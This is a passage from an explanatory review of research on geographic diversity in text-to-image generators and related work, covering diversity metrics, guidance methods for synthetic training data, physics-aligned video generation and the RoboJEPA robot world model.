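*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Romero-Soriano was again last author and co-led the research with Drozdzal. The images showed six kinds of object and came from GeoDE and two of the earlier generators.

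In one task, annotators compared two images and chose which showed an object more like the one in a reference image, and which was more appealing. In the other, they saw a single image and marked the geographic regions where such an object or background might be found.

People were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region as typical. In generated images, outsiders often accepted stereotypes that locals rejected, such as rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa, or plates of meat and potatoes for Europe. Some annotators said they had searched Google for pictures to help them decide, which could bring the internet's biases into the human judgements.

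This complicates the usual assumption that human opinion is the standard for checking automatic scores. A panel of outsiders might have approved the images that *DIG In* scored low. Hall and colleagues recommended asking people both inside and outside a region, and reporting their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. Their evidence is limited because only one person from each region judged each image, so any single disagreement could be personal rather than regional, and because each region had only 15 to 25 annotators.

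Among the automatic tools, two newer feature extractors, CLIP and DINOv2, matched human judgements of similarity better than InceptionV3 did. This held for images from all three regions and for annotators in all three, so InceptionV3 seems to measure similarity less well in general, not just for images from outside the West. It is unclear how much the regional gaps in *DIG In* would change with a better extractor.

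CLIPScore reliably indicated whether the object was present. Annotators nearly always saw the object in images that scored above a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the source of the images. But CLIPScore was a poor measure of whether an image represented a region. When the text named the region, generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were strongly stereotyped, could score 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs. Including the region in the text would therefore reward stereotypes, which supports the earlier decision to compare images only with the object's name.

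### Objects and backgrounds

A low score for generated images of a "car in Africa" could come from the car, the desert behind it or both. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) introduced Decomposed-DIG, a method that evaluates the object and background separately. Students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the experiments, and Romero-Soriano was sixth of nine authors.

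First, a program outlines the object. A vision transformer, which processes an image as small square patches, then produces one list of numbers from the object's patches and another from the remaining patches. Precision and coverage are calculated as before. The transformer replaced InceptionV3, but it too was trained on ImageNet, so the concern about Western bias remains.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that had done best in *DIG In*. Its objects were more realistic than its backgrounds, and the gaps between regions were 1.7 times as large for backgrounds as for objects. Background coverage was twice as high for Southeast Asia as for Africa, while object coverage was only 1.2 times as high in the best region as in the worst. Africa's backgrounds rarely included paved streets or plain grey buildings. None of the cars generated for Africa was a red sedan, and more than 90%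 were dirty and rusty. The images for Europe also had oddities, including cooking pots left outdoors beside brick walls.

Since backgrounds were the larger problem, Sureddy and colleagues tried prompts that might put less emphasis on the place. They replaced "car in Europe" with "European car", and made the same change for every object and region.

| Score | "Car in Europe" | "European car" |
|---|---|---|
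| Object precision, average | 0.617 | 0.665 |
| Object coverage, average | 0.377 | 0.390 |
| Object coverage, worst region | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Background precision, average | 0.481 | 0.466 |
| Background coverage, average | 0.383 | 0.461 |
| Background coverage, worst region | 0.278 | 0.423 |

Background coverage in the worst region rose by 52%, with little loss elsewhere. This suggests that the model could already produce more varied scenes and that the usual wording had limited it. The model still missed more than half of the real backgrounds.

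### GeoDiv: a test without reference photographs

The most recent check is *GeoDiv*, by Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), researchers outside Meta. They tested four models on 10 kinds of object in 16 countries, with 160,000 images in all and no reference photographs. Language models wrote questions about each kind of object and its surroundings, such as what type of road is visible, and listed possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can interpret pictures, then answered the questions for each image.

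The diversity score for a question with n possible answers is:

score = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1)

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread, and exp(H) is the effective number of different answers. With four types of road, the score is 0 if every image shows the same type, 0.33 if the images split evenly between two, and 1 if all four are equally common. Gemini also rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how wealthy each scene looked and how well kept the object was.

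Gemini's answers about objects and backgrounds matched those of human annotators 86% of the time. Its wealth ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown. But no raters were available from Nigeria, one of the countries that the models made look poorest.

*GeoDiv* supports two of the earlier findings. In generated images, backgrounds varied less than objects, with average scores of 0.31 and 0.44, while GeoDE's real photographs scored 0.42 and 0.60. In generated pictures of cars in Nigeria, 77% of the backgrounds had dirt or gravel roads, whereas 85% of those for the United States had paved roads. Newer models also tended to be less diverse. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newer and weaker of the two versions in *DIG In*, was the oldest of the four models in *GeoDiv* and had the most varied objects, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.40 for version 3.5. The differences are modest,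 but the claim that newer models had lost diversity is now based on more than one pair of versions.

The ranking of places differs from that in *DIG In*, where Africa did worse than Europe. Egypt was the most diverse country overall, while Japan, Britain, the United States and India were among the least diverse. Wealthier countries tended to score slightly lower.

Both results can be right because the two methods measure different things. Coverage measures how much of a region's real variety a model reproduces. *GeoDiv* measures how evenly the images spread over a list of answers, whether or not the country really looks like that. Images of Egypt could therefore vary more than images of Britain and still leave out more of what is there. Of the Egyptian houses generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% were made of stone. An even spread can also be the wrong goal. If nearly all of a country's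 roads are paved, an accurate set of images will get a low score for roads.

Researchers don't need reference photographs, so they can add any country or object, but they must rely on language models to list the possibilities and on another model to recognise them. The results cover only four generators, all from 2024 or earlier.

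## Can image generators be made more diverse, and where did that work lead?

Researchers can get more varied pictures from an image generator without retraining it, most effectively by steering it toward a few real photographs. Romero-Soriano and her colleagues showed this in 2024 with everyday objects from around the world. They then used similar steering to produce training data for other systems. By 2026 she was also working on videos that obey the laws of physics and on models that let robots plan.

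### What newer models gained and lost

*DIG In* had suggested, based mainly on two versions of Stable Diffusion, that newer generators were less diverse. But results also depend on settings that users can change, so a newer model might look worse only because of the settings used. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) compared models across many settings in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. Romero-Soriano and Drozdzal were joint last authors.

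They presented the results as Pareto fronts. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 for consistency and 0.3 for diversity, a second scores 0.6 for both, and a third scores 0.5 for both. The second beats the third on both, so there is no reason to use the third. The first is more consistent and the second is more diverse, so both are on the Pareto front, the set of options where any gain in one quality means a loss in the other.

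The setting with the largest effect was the guidance scale, w, which controls how strictly a model follows the prompt. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

output = w · (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) · (estimate without prompt)

At w = 1, the formula uses only the first estimate. At w = 7.5, it takes 7.5 times the first and subtracts 6.5 times the second, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. Astolfi and colleagues also tried generating several images and keeping those with the highest CLIPScores. Raising w and selecting by CLIPScore both generally increased consistency and realism but reduced diversity. Raising w above 7.5 did not make most models' images more realistic.

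Changing the settings did not make the newer models as diverse as the older ones. On a standard set of captioned photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were the most diverse of four versions, while the newer XL was the most consistent. XL-Turbo, a faster model distilled from XL, had the highest precision, but it was only slightly more realistic than 2.1 and far less diverse. The realism ranking depended on the feature extractor, though. XL had low precision with InceptionV3, probably because its smooth images lack fine detail, but ranked first with a newer extractor.

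The oldest version, 1.5, was on the Pareto front for every region in GeoDE. Africa and West Asia generally had the worst fronts, and the gaps between regions grew as realism increased. XL brought Africa closer to Europe and the Americas on consistency and diversity, but that improvement disappeared in XL-Turbo.

Low diversity hardly matters to someone who wants one attractive picture, and developers have mostly tuned their models to please such users. Astolfi and colleagues argued that a world model needs realism, consistency and diversity. They had in mind a generator that supplies images to train other systems. Unrealistic images would teach those systems the wrong appearance of things, images that don't match their prompts would carry the wrong labels, and a narrow set would leave out much of the world.

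They tested only open models, and the four that worked from text alone all belonged to one family. They could not isolate the effect of training data, because most developers do not disclose how they filter it. They did not establish whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

### Steering with the Vendi Score

Romero-Soriano was last author on *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024). Its method, c-VSG, changes how a latent diffusion model removes noise without modifying the model itself.

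It uses the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. A program first compares every pair among n images and puts the similarities in a table, K, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Then:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1 and reflect how evenly the variety is spread. For two images with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 for identical images (eigenvalues 1 and 0), about 1.75 for images with a similarity of 0.5 (eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25), and 2 for unrelated images (eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5).

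To generate a set of images, c-VSG works like this:

1. The model generates a first image, which goes into a memory bank.
2. For the next image, the model starts from new noise. At every fifth step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like.
3. It nudges the image in the direction that raises the Vendi Score of the estimate together with the memory bank. This pushes the image away from earlier ones.
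4. It also nudges the image in the direction that lowers the Vendi Score of the estimate together with two real photographs of the object. This pulls the image towards them, usually with twice the weight of the push.
5. The finished image joins the memory bank, and the process repeats.

Askari Hemmat and colleagues tested each half of the method on GeoDE with Stable Diffusion 1.5. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either one is low.

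| Method | F1, average | F1, worst region | Precision | Recall | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Push only | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
| Pull only | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.261 |
| Push and pull | 0.455 | 0.444 | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

With both halves of the method, average F1 rose by a quarter and the worst region's F1 by more than a third, though Africa still scored lowest. The push away from earlier pictures, used alone, raised recall but lowered precision and CLIPScore, because a picture can differ from earlier ones without looking like anything real. Some of the resulting images included objects with unrealistic shapes and colours, and some looked like old black-and-white photographs.

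The pull toward real photographs alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain in average F1, so most of the improvement did not come from the Vendi Score's push for variety. Some of the gain may also reflect GeoDE's style, because the two examples came from the same collection as the photographs used for scoring, though none were reused. Objects became larger and more central, as GeoDE's rules require, and a stronger pull could turn cars to face the camera.

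Using recall also made the method look better. A few bizarre images can inflate recall, as *DIG In* had warned. *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance* (Dall’Asen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with coverage instead. In that test, c-VSG raised average F1 only from 0.412 to 0.435, and the push alone lowered it to 0.353. F1 for the worst region, now the Americas instead of Africa, still rose clearly, from 0.346 to 0.412.

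In a preliminary study with 900 annotations from five countries, human annotators also judged the variety of c-VSG's images to be closer to that of real photographs 1.44 times as often as the unsteered model's. Cars and cooking pots in the images generated for Africa looked less dilapidated too, though Askari Hemmat and colleagues warned that harmful portrayals could remain.

Steering increased the time per image from 2.49 seconds to 6.69. Applying it only at every 25th step cut this to 2.95 seconds and still gave an average F1 of 0.420. A rival method that steers away from the region's name reached the same F1 in 3.20 seconds without using any photographs. This result fits the earlier finding that naming a region brings out stereotypes.

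The method also needs someone to supply the photographs. In these tests, a program picked two at random for each object from all regions combined. Choosing them separately for each region made little difference, except to recall in the worst-performing region, and using 20 instead of two barely changed average F1. Two photographs can show what a real stove looks like, but not how stoves vary across West Asia. A company using the method would have to decide whose stoves to show, and using pictures from DollarStreet would skew the results towards poorer homes.

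### Diversity as training data

In the abstract of a DaSCI talk, *Generative models as queryable world models*, Romero-Soriano asked whether current image generators are optimised to work as world models, and how best to guide them to produce useful training images. The Pareto fronts suggest that current generators are not optimised to work as world models. Two papers from 2025 address how to guide them.

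She was last author of the first, by Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. Its starting point is that adding more generated images helps less and less, because many of them repeat what a classifier has already learned. Deliberate Practice therefore generates images during training. A classifier learns from an initial set until its accuracy on real test photographs stops rising. The generator then makes new images, steered towards ones for which the classifier has high entropy:

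H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to category i. If it gives a picture 99% for "school bus" and 1% for "truck", H is 0.06. At 50% each, H is 0.69, so the classifier can learn more from the picture. The new images go into the training set, and the cycle repeats. For school buses, the early additions had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

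On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, 640,000 images made this way gave better results than 13 million made in advance. Each image took 1.82 times as long to generate, but the method needed about a fifth of the computation required to generate a large set and discard the easy images. Too much steering lowered accuracy, probably because it produced odd, misleading images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also showed mathematically that, for a simple linear classifier, concentrating on hard examples helps only up to a point.

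The best classifier trained on generated images still did much worse on real photographs than one trained on real photographs. It classified 55.1% of them correctly after training on 9.1 million images, while the other classified 82.6% correctly after training on 1.3 million. It did better than the other on sketches (36.0% against 32.5%) and on artistic renderings such as paintings (57.2% against 44.6%). The method still used 50,000 real labelled photographs to decide when to add images.

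Chamfer Guidance, the method that Dall'Asen and colleagues introduced, brings back the real examples. Romero-Soriano was sixth of seven authors. It steers a batch of generated images, Y, towards a small set of real ones, X, by reducing the Chamfer distance between them:

distance = average over X of (distance to nearest image in Y)² + average over Y of (distance to nearest image in X)²

The first part is large when a real image has no generated image near it, so reducing it adds diversity. The second is large when a generated image resembles no real image, so reducing it adds realism. Suppose images were points on a line, with real ones at 0 and 4 and generated ones at 0 and 1. The first part is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 and the second is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The quickest way to reduce the total is to move the generated image at 1 towards the real image at 4, which has no generated image near it.

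This method needs no memory bank and doesn't have to balance a push against a pull. With four real examples on GeoDE, its coverage-based F1 averaged 0.500 and was 0.469 in the worst region. It also made better use of extra examples than c-VSG did. On ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5, coverage rose from 0.833 with two real examples per category to 0.912 with 32, compared with 0.603 for the unsteered model at its usual guidance scale.

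Dall'Asen and colleagues then trained classifiers on 1.3 million generated images and tested them on real ones.

| Training images | Accuracy with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy with Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, ordinary guidance | 47.67% | 37.83% |
| Generated, Chamfer Guidance | 54.91% | 53.66% |
| Generated, ordinary guidance, plus 32,000 real | 59.07% | 55.65% |
| Generated, Chamfer Guidance, plus 32,000 real | 63.81% | 62.61% |

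Under ordinary guidance, the newer generator's images were ten points less useful because they were less diverse. Chamfer Guidance removed most of that gap. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods have the same real photographs, and the gain there is about five points for the older model and seven for the newer one. The 32,000 real photographs alone gave 34.05%, so generated images help a great deal when real ones are scarce. However, Chamfer Guidance works from category names and would need an extra system to find suitable examples for free-form prompts.

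Diversity in this work is meant to help a classifier learn from the generated images. In the fairness papers the images were the end product, and they were good if people in each region could recognise the variety of their own surroundings. An image of a school bus in a colour that no school uses can be excellent training data even though it misrepresents the world. Because ImageNet is mostly Western, accuracy on it is weak evidence that a classifier works in Accra. Chamfer Guidance serves both training and regional representation, because the same team tested it on GeoDE. The main results for Deliberate Practice are accuracy scores and do not compare regions.

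### Video that obeys physics

Romero-Soriano and Drozdzal again shared last authorship on *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Video generators often produce impossible events, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. The paper's method, WMReward, uses a second model to find the more plausible videos among those a generator can already make.

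The second model is V-JEPA 2, which learned from real video by predicting the features of hidden parts instead of their exact pixels. It receives the first frames of a generated clip and predicts the features of the next ones. The program compares this prediction with what the generator actually made:

surprise = average of (1 − cosine similarity between predicted and actual features)

In the simplest version, the generator makes 16 videos and the program keeps the one with the lowest surprise score. The program can also use the score to steer each video as the generator removes noise.

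The main test was Physics-IQ, which contains 396 real videos of events such as moving fluids and colliding solids, according to INSAIT's *New Benchmark “Physics-IQ” Challenges AI Video Models’ Understanding of the Physical World*. A generator is given three seconds of video and must produce the next five. WMReward raised the score of MAGI-1, a leading generator, from 55.22% to 62.00%. The team's official entry scored 62.64% and won the Physics-IQ contest. The contest was a guest challenge at a workshop of ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, in Honolulu (Physics-IQ, 2025).

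Choosing among videos produced most of the gain, reaching 60.34% on its own with 16 times the usual computation. Adding steering raised the score by less than two more points and brought the total to about 80 times the usual computation. Human judges noticed a smaller difference, preferring the physics of the adjusted MAGI-1 videos in 54.9% of comparisons on this benchmark, excluding ties.

The surprise score does not depend on the prompt. In a separate test with text prompts, MAGI-1's pass rate for physics rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, but its pass rate for following the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Human judges saw almost no loss in prompt following. Yuan and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2 had a limited ability to model weight and friction. Always keeping the most predictable of 16 videos could also make the results less diverse, a problem for anyone using them as training data, but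 the main experiments did not measure diversity.

### RoboJEPA

Her most recent paper, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), extends this kind of world model to robots, with models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Romero-Soriano was ninth of 12 authors, so her contribution is hard to judge.

The model takes a proposed action and features of the current camera images, and predicts the features that will follow. To plan, the program starts with a picture of the desired result, tries many sequences of actions in the model, and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. The robot carries out an action, and the program plans again. With the largest model, planning takes several seconds.

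The main finding was that prediction error, L, falls with training computation, C, along a regular curve:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited training computation, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters. It then predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001. Developers could use such a curve to decide whether a larger model is worth its cost. The curve also suggests that, with the present data, more computation would improve these models only a little.

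On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. π0.5, a leading model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the largest model received a picture of the goal while π0.5 received a sentence, and the two were trained differently.

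"World model" has a narrower meaning here than in the Pareto front study, where it meant a generator that should reproduce the full variety of the world. RoboJEPA makes one prediction for each action, and that prediction is good if it matches what happens next.

### How she and her institutions describe her work

Romero-Soriano describes her latest research as finding ways to get useful and physically plausible synthetic data from generative models. The highlights she chose include synthetic training images, the Physics-IQ win and an image generator built for research on representation diversity. She also lists the ReGenAI workshops, but she does not name responsible AI or geographic fairness as a current focus.

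Mila still describes her research as being at the intersection of generative models, computer vision and responsible AI, and names representation diversity among her recent aims. CIFAR also lists responsible AI, along with generative modelling and active sensing. Both biographies may be older than her own, although Mila's list of her papers is recent enough to include RoboJEPA. Her papers since 2025 fit her own description better. Of the four covered here, only the Chamfer Guidance paper tests geographic diversity in its main experiments.
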